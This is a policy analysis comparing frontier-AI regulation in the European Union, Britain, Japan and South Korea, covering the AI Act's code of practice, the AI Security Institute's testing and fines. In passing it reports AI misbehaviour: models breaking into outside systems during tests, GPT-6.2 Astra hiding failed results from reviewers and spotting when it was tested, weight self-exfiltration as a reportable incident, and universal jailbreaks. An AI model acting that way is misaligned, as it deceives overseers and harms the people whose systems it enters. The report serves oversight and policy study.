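California has more power over AI developers than most states do because OpenAI and several other leading developers are based there, so its courts can order changes inside their laboratories. Those courts have much less power over a Chinese company that publishes its model weights from Beijing.

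## The European Union: binding rules before harm

A company that wants to sell a frontier model in the European Union must follow the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, wherever it trained the model. The Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

Under this approach, developers know their duties before they build anything, which is its main attraction. A regulator can also fine a company for skipping a test even if the model turns out to be harmless.

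Binding rules also protect careful companies from careless competitors. If testing is voluntary, a developer that delays a launch by a month to finish its tests may lose customers to one that skips them. A rule that applies to both, whether or not they volunteered, removes most of that disadvantage. Microsoft was not part of the White House accord of September 2026, but in Europe it has the same duties as OpenAI.

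### Which models owe safety duties

European legislators added a two-tier chapter on general-purpose models late in the drafting, after ChatGPT appeared. CSIS puts the lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP, above which developers must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. Safety duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model is about as capable as the most advanced ones and classifies it as posing "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

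A developer can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts it appointed to advise it. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a copy of the relevant articles and recitals, lists the factors the Commission should weigh, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could use this power to designate a strong model that is below the threshold, like DeepSeek-R1. Officials would have to notice such a model first, because it would not have crossed the threshold that normally prompts a developer to notify them.

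### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 of the Act (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*) sets four duties for the developer of such a model. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from intruders.

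The Act's four duties don't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The EU left those details to a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the Act, and a developer that doesn't sign can show compliance in another way.

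A signatory first writes a safety framework that must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and specifies the safeguards each level would require. It also estimates when it will reach the next level, which gives the AI Office a forecast of dangerous capabilities.

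Before launch, the company tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risks are too high, it must hold the model back, add safeguards and assess it again. The commitment covers development and use as well as sale. The company also defines "acceptable". The AI Office can challenge its reasoning, but neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum risk, such as a yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack.

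### What the AI Office receives for one model

The developer of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example knows from the start that the model will cross the threshold. If it has signed the code, it owes the AI Office the following:

| When | What the developer sends |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | A notification, which the Act itself requires |
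| Within five business days of approving its framework, which it must do within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before launch | The full framework |
| By launch day | A Model Report |
| At least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | An updated Model Report |
| Two to 15 days after learning of its model's part in a serious incident, depending on the harm | A first incident report |
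| Every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then within 60 days | Progress reports and a final report |

The Model Report is the most useful of these documents. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The developer gives the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. It also describes how it has used the model to build or check other models and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

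The report may arrive too late to affect the launch. The AI Office can learn months in advance that a model is coming, but the code lets the developer wait until launch day to send the test results. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. People could then be using the model for three weeks before officials see all the results. European medicines regulators, by contrast, examine the evidence before a company can sell a drug.

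American developers may also leave out anything US national security law forbids them to share. That could include their scores on the White House's classified cyber benchmarks, which would be among the most useful results for European officials.

### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Its partial signature makes little difference for catastrophic risk. All five companies that let CAISI test their models in the United States have accepted the safety chapter.

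Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the signatories either. The four duties in Article 55 would still apply to any of these companies that offered a model above the threshold in Europe, but the code's deadlines would not. If one of its models carried out a serious cyberattack, Meta would have to report it "without undue delay", a vaguer deadline than the code's five days. The difference could matter, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models had been involved in recent hacking incidents.

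### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office can start by demanding information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it.

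The rules for these evaluations are unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to turn off logging of their work, so that it can't learn what they are testing and prepare its next model to pass.

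The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a developer had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model, officials would probably have to evaluate the model first, which is slower. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

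Models already on the market have more time, because the rules become enforceable for them only after two years, in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### The first inquiries

The AI Office has used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

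OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced closer questioning, after models from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, an EU official said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The AI Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays reporting from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had gone on to evaluate a model, restrict one or fine a developer.

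The inquiry could determine how far the Act applies to work inside a laboratory. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this means the Act does not cover testing.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before launch counted. The case for the exemption also looks weak for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. It looks strongest for a model that a developer never sells and uses only to build its successors. That would be an unfortunate gap, since such a model could be the company's most capable.

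### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Days before enforcement began, the EU postponed a different part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems. These are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The rules for these uses will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts will apply from August 2028, a year late. The University of Turku attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready.

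The high-risk rules cover what an employer or a bank does with AI. The Omnibus did not change the frontier duties, which cover the underlying model. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, found that the law rolled back nothing already in force and added two new prohibited practices.

### Foreign models and a small office

The EU's leverage over American and Chinese developers comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. Developers do not train a separate frontier model for Europeans, so the tests and security measures they adopt to comply with EU rules will often protect people elsewhere too.

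The developer could instead keep the model out of Europe. It could still train the model, use it internally and sell it in other countries, and a criminal abroad could use the model to attack a European hospital. The hospital might not have the same model to defend itself, just as many Europeans did not have Mythos. This objection is largely right. The prospect of losing European sales may persuade a company to make a model safer, but the Act cannot stop a company from training one if it is willing to give up those sales.

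The staffing problem is easier to fix. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received an August request. Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Outside experts can help, and the code makes developers do most of the testing and writing. But the office still needs enough experienced people to recognise when a long, technical report is wrong.

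The rules could also become outdated, although the Commission can raise the compute threshold without a new law, and the code calls for state-of-the-art tests instead of a fixed list. If the threshold stays the same, a projected 165 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, about four for each of those 40 specialists.

One exemption in the code may already be out of date. The security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. When the drafters wrote this in 2025, the best downloadable models were well behind the frontier. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and once Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, OpenAI could argue that Astra is exempt. An overall score is a poor basis for that argument, because a model that is weaker on average may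 still be better at designing pathogens. The Act's own cybersecurity duty would still apply, but the drafters should rewrite the exemption.

Political pressure could weaken enforcement without changing any of these rules. Stan mentions a tariff threat from President Trump in connection with the EU's new powers. Repealing the model duties would take a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states, and even the Omnibus, a determined effort to simplify the Act, left them in place. But the Commission both decides whether to open a case and negotiates trade with Washington. It could decline to open a case against an American developer to protect European exporters, and outsiders might never learn that this was the reason.

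### Incentives, near misses and the power to act

The seven criteria show a mismatch between the AI Office's legal powers and what it is likely to know. The EU has the strongest legal position on independent checks of the regimes considered so far. No American agency can compel comparable access to a model, and China's regulator concentrates on content. The code also requires outside evaluators, with exceptions, although CSIS notes that the final version narrowed this requirement after heated debate.

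Officials can see much less before release and during internal use. This weakens their power to stop a model, since they can't use the emergency procedure without evidence of a breach. A whistleblower could supply that evidence, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people working with developers can report violations. CSIS considers Europe's whistleblower law strict, but an engineer in San Francisco may doubt that it would protect them from an American employer.

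The fines are large enough to matter. A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. The developer in the earlier example saved that amount each year by skipping a precaution, so the fine would cancel the saving only if the Commission imposed the maximum every year. Exclusion from the European market is a stronger threat. If a developer with $50 billion in turnover made a fifth of its sales in Europe, a ban would put $10 billion a year at risk.

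Victims can also sue. From 9 December 2026, a revised Product Liability Directive will treat newly sold software as a product, so claimants will not have to prove that its maker was careless. This helps with ordinary harm but does not address losses larger than the company's assets.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt, and the code explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. This is much better than California's narrower rule on stolen weights. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting a near miss, which it defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The developer may have to review its framework and update its Model Report after a near miss, so officials should hear about it eventually, though perhaps too late to warn other companies.

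The Act is harder to undo than an American executive order, but the Commission can choose not to enforce it, which leaves room for industry and foreign governments to apply pressure. The Act reaches widely across borders for models that companies sell as a service, but it is much weaker for open weights because a recall order cannot retrieve downloaded copies.

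## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without powers of compulsion

Britain has no statute written for frontier models, but it appears to have more government staff who can test them than the European Union does. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has over a hundred technical staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. AISI examines the models that developers agree to show it and reports its findings, but it cannot order anyone to act on them.

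### Expertise before law

Supporters of this arrangement argue that a state must be able to judge a model before it can regulate it. Narayan's example is the factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect children working in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AI regulators have a harder job, because an inspector could see a child at a loom, while specialists may need weeks to find out what a model can do.

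Companies may also give an institute they trust access that a law would not secure. A company might show a research partner an unfinished model or pass on an engineer's private worry, but send a regulator only what its lawyers had approved. A research institute can also change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for anyone to amend a rule.

But the factory inspectors are an awkward example for a voluntary system. The 1833 Act let them enter any working mill and take evidence on oath, so mill owners could not choose what to show them.

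### How AISI tests a model

The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed that governments could test new models before release. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security.

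The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The new money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI will get only part of it.

In a pre-release test, the developer lets AISI staff use a nearly finished model, normally through a remote connection that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Some developers also supply a version with fewer safeguards, as they do for CAISI. Testers usually start with question sets, which are quick to run. They then give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare the model's results with those of earlier models.

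Other testers attack the safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says they found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. But these jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, finding one took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

The developer can learn the results before launch and fix what the testers found, but the public usually waits longer for them. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their findings four weeks after the release.

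A worrying result may persuade a developer to add safeguards or delay a launch, but AISI cannot require either. It could publish a damning result, at the risk that the company would refuse AISI's next request. Worrying results can also prompt ministers to strengthen the government's own defences. Two pilots have used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

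### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and Zero Energy imitates a company's network. AISI had hardened it and had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

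Models have improved quickly at this kind of task. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Mythos did in April. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy.

A real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. For judging capability, the missing safeguards matter least, since anyone who stole the weights could remove them, and the missing defenders matter more, because a security team might have noticed the intruder. AISI should repeat the runs without the setup error. Although a real attack would be harder, an attacker could afford to fail often, because a hundred attempts at the median cost would come to about $17,000.

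AISI says the result supports the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had given both models. OpenAI's own framework determined the consequences of that rating. If OpenAI had chosen a lower rating, AISI could have told the company and ministers that it disagreed, but no British law specific to AI would have let AISI or ministers stop the release.

### Whose goodwill the institute needs

Within months of its launch, AISI had trouble getting access to models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the Bletchley agreement. The MPs wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

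By October 2026 AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with leading developers and the US government. AISI may also need the US government's goodwill, since the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, taken literally, cut off British government testers as well as ordinary customers.

Voluntary access also gives the state a misleading sample, because developers that have cut corners have more reason to refuse a test than those confident in their safeguards. If five developers cooperate and a sixth does not, AISI will know least about the sixth, which may be the one that most needs checking.

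### A promised bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government used that July's King's Speech, which sets out legislative plans, to say it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it named no bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

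The government then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers first wanted to align with the Trump administration, and later decided to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright. That tied a fairly narrow safety measure to one of the most bitter disputes in AI policy. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

Waiting had some advantages. A law drafted in 2024 would have predated Mythos and might have relied on a compute threshold that too many models now exceed. But a short act giving AISI the right to test models would not have needed a detailed list of dangers.

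### A clause in the cyber bill

Ministers have since turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. In September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

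On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. It also began planning for emergencies involving AI agents. Such emergencies could spread faster than those governments usually handle. Narayan asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to forbid a release.

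A week later the government tabled a new clause. Smith (2026) opposes the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* and says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that disobeyed could face sanctions. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government describes a narrower purpose of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring.

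On Smith's reading, a developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. The developer's duties would depend on who its customers were, rather than on computing power, as in Europe, or public influence, as in China. That makes sense for protecting a power station, but it is a poor way to find the most dangerous models because it would miss one that a company used only internally. A developer could also become a critical supplier without knowing it, as Moonshot might if a British water company downloaded its weights.

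The clause was not yet law in early December. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass the bill, but would also table another amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services. Even after the bill passes, ministers will have to consult industry and write secondary legislation, the detailed rules made under an act.

Smith objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. The objection is fair, and the later consultation only partly addresses it, because Parliament can usually accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it.

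Smith also objects that regulation delays access to models that British companies need to defend themselves. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier law, so other causes must explain most of its delays. If Europe's AI rules caused the whole gap between Britain and the EU, they would affect about one release in 25. That effect is worth taking seriously, though delaying a model like Mythos matters much more than delaying a minor update.

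### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, has proposed going much further than the clause. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each. The committee values AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, disclosure of an incident, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about safety.

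Other jurisdictions have at least partial answers to most of the ten gaps:

| Gap in Britain | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | US states define catastrophic harm, but nobody sets a maximum risk |
| Legal right to access models | EU officials can request weights and source code |
| Independent checks of safety claims | EU code's outside evaluators; Illinois audits from 2028 |
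| Controls on training, containment and internal use | California's summaries of internal risk |
| Safety evidence before release | China's filing, mainly for content; EU reports by launch day |
| Compulsory incident reports | China, the EU and three US states |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | China and the EU |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | EU recall orders, which cannot retrieve copies |
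| Liability and redress | EU product liability rules |
| Whistleblower protection | The EU, California and Illinois |

Britain has a precedent for closing the fifth gap, since its nuclear operators already have to present a safety case. The eighth gap is the hardest to close because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and Britain cannot stop them.

The committee proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could do the most to strengthen AISI. At present, a developer can ignore a bad test result without breaking any AI-specific law. The duty would require it to explain why it released the model anyway, and AISI's findings would be evidence against it. Criminal penalties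 would do less, because many attackers live abroad and penalties for misuse do not prevent laboratory accidents.

The committee wants ministers to explain how old and new laws would fit together. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so an answer is due in January 2027.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement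 had come "a lot closer in recent months".

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the evidence behind the UK's warning. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI has no right to enter either company and examine this work, although automated research inside developers is central to its warning.

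In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. The extra information made the reviewer worse, which is especially discouraging for developers who hope to use AI to supervise AI. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested, and compulsory access would not solve that problem.

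Andy Burnham published the letter the next day and announced an AI Cabinet committee that he will chair. He also called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact's principles are human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked companies to work with AISI. The letter shows that an institute without legal powers can get a prime minister's attention within a day. Burnham could respond mostly by making requests of developers and offering them expert help.

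### Would compulsion end the cooperation?

If companies came to see AISI as a regulator, they might give it only what the law required. OpenAI's meagre response to California's subpoena, as the state describes it, partly supports this worry. But California was investigating possible violations that could lead to large penalties, and a company has less reason to resist a routine test before launch.

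Some evidence from Europe suggests the opposite. The leading American developers except Meta accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code, and two of them volunteered information about their incidents, even though the Commission had, or would soon have, the power to fine them. But the Commission has not yet used its strongest inspection powers, so nobody knows how companies will react when officials ask for a model's weights.

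Britain also has less bargaining power than the EU. Its market has fewer than 70 million people, against the EU's 450 million, so a developer would lose less by leaving. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and could not easily move its researchers to avoid a test.

Parliament could reduce the risk by leaving AISI as a research body and giving a separate regulator the power to demand access when a developer refuses. Companies that already cooperate would notice little change, while a company that refused would lose its advantage over them. Developers might still fear that AISI would pass what they told it to the regulator, so the law would have to limit what the two bodies shared, except in cases of serious danger. Developers would probably be somewhat less frank, but that seems acceptable in return for being able to test one that refuses, particularly since voluntary access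 failed in 2024 without any threat of compulsion.

### Good tests, few consequences

Of the seven criteria, Britain does best on independent checking. Unlike a private auditor, AISI does not depend on developers for fees, and it tests dangerous capabilities directly. It has good access to models before release when the developer agrees, but it has no right to see internal deployment.

Britain's power to stop a model is much weaker. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency and might use them to close a British data centre. They could not switch off a model running in Virginia, and they would probably have to wait until serious harm was happening or imminent.

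Britain has no frontier AI law, so a developer that skips an expensive precaution faces no fine under one. The cyber bill, as ministers introduced it in 2025, allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If that applied to a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $2 billion, more than the $1.5 billion a year saved by the developer in the earlier example. But the bill concerns the security of essential services, so it might not cover precautions against biological weapons. Developers can also shift ordinary liability to the businesses that use their models, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

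Near misses can easily go unreported. The cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but that duty would fall on the victim. In November 2026 an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said AI had assisted it. A developer that noticed a failed attempt at a similar attack would have no specific legal duty to tell the British government.

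AISI has survived under three prime ministers from two parties, a better record of continuity than the American federal government's. No statute protects it, though, so a minister could narrow its work without Parliament's approval. It also depends on companies for access, which may make it reluctant to criticise them.

AISI's influence reaches beyond Britain because it tests the American models that other countries use, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other governments. It plans to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham hopes to secure the compact at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

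## Japan, South Korea and Singapore: light law and guidance that can be revised

Japan, South Korea and Singapore mostly use frontier models that American and Chinese companies have trained. All three rely heavily on soft law, which is official guidance with no penalty for ignoring it. Japan also has a law without fines, which its government now wants to strengthen. South Korea also has a law with binding duties and small fines, but it has put off collecting the fines. Singapore publishes voluntary tests and frameworks for companies.

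### Agile governance

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has written the fullest account of why a government might prefer guidance. METI calls its approach agile governance. Its *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022) describes this as designing a governance system and then continually evaluating and improving it.

METI's Hiroki Habuka explains the idea as two loops. The inner loop is the ordinary business routine of planning, acting, checking the results and correcting mistakes. In the outer loop, people reassess the risks and whether they still have the right goals. Both companies and officials are supposed to run both loops. For a frontier model, the goal might be to keep it from helping an amateur make a pathogen. The developer would choose and test the safeguards, and officials would revise the goal if models became dangerous in some other way.

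The main argument for this approach, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* puts it, is that detailed rules written in advance soon become obsolete and may hinder innovation. Agile governance can include strong rules. Members of Japan's regulatory reform council wrote in June 2026 that modernising regulation includes creating or strengthening rules where the risk calls for it (落合, 中室 and colleagues, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*). China's State Council also uses the phrase "agile governance", and China's system includes compulsory filing.

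Revisable guidance suits catastrophic risk less well than ordinary harm because it depends on learning from results. If chatbots give bad medical advice, officials will soon see complaints and can change the guidance. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so officials would have to learn from near misses, which companies have little reason to report voluntarily.

### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. One aim is to make Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", according to an official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*.

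Under Article 7 of Japan's AI act, businesses that use AI or sell AI products "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and citizens need only try to. The English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), contains no penalty for a business that refuses. In *APAC AI Monitor* (2025), the law firm Hogan Lovells reads the duty as non-binding. Under Article 13, the government is to write guidelines, and under Article 16 it is to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice.

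The Japan AI Safety Institute evaluates models and helps develop standards. Ten ministries and five public bodies set it up in February 2024, according to *Japan's AI Governance* (2026). The paper describes the country's business guidelines as voluntary in form but the baseline in practice.

Japanese ministries have long practised administrative guidance, steering companies with requests instead of orders, and companies have often felt pressure to comply. In the postwar decades, ministries also controlled things the companies needed. In 1965 METI's predecessor asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 now forbids officials to punish a company for declining guidance, but large companies still have reason to comply because they want subsidies,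 public contracts and good relations with their ministries.

An American AI developer needs much less from a Japanese ministry. Some companies did not cooperate when the government used Article 16 to investigate, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The official document it cites does not identify the companies or the subject of investigation, so they may not have been foreign. Either way, within about 18 months of the law's passage, some companies had not met their duty to cooperate.

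A government working group cited that failure in November 2026 as one reason to change the law. It proposed requiring providers of highly capable AI services to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend precautions and, if necessary, order them. The rules would cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan, and the safety institute would have a larger role. The group has not said how capable a model must be to fall under the rules.

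Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google opposed duties that apply before release and wanted incident reports only for events that had caused serious damage in Japan. Its proposal would exclude reports of near misses, which are the reports agile governance most depends on.

The proposed penalties are "indirect", meaning that a company would be punished for defying a government order or demand for information, but not for neglecting safety itself. This avoids punishing a company for breaking a vague standard, but officials have to discover the problem first. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports maximum penalties of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, along with on-site inspections. The fine is trivial compared with the $1.5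 billion yearly saving in the earlier example. The prison term could matter more, because an executive would have to serve it personally.

A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Ministers still have to finish drafting it and submit it to the Diet.

### South Korea: binding duties, deferred fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for "high-impact" uses of AI, for labelling generated content and for the safety of high-performance systems. The safety rules, in Article 32, are the most relevant to catastrophic risk.

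The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that generally sets the threshold for these safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds risk-based criteria. Developers of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, manage incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT by set deadlines.

Only three models were that large in May 2026, and they would also have to meet the other criteria. Korean models have been much smaller. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest at the start of 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Counting only those 33 billion, its training took about 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold.

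In practice, the safety duties are aimed at foreign developers. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that both companies must do so, which at least gives the ministry someone in Seoul to hold responsible.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, calls compute thresholds blunt and proposes judging systems by their performance instead. The criticism is persuasive here because a Korean company could build a strong model without coming near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the original GPT-4 with only about twice as much computation as A.X K1. Judging models by what they can do would therefore bring more of them under the safety duties, a result ITIF might not welcome.

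The Act has no criminal penalties. The ministry first orders a company to correct a violation and can fine it up to 30 million won ($20,300) if it ignores the order, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. It would take more than 70,000 maximum fines a year to offset the $1.5 billion saving.

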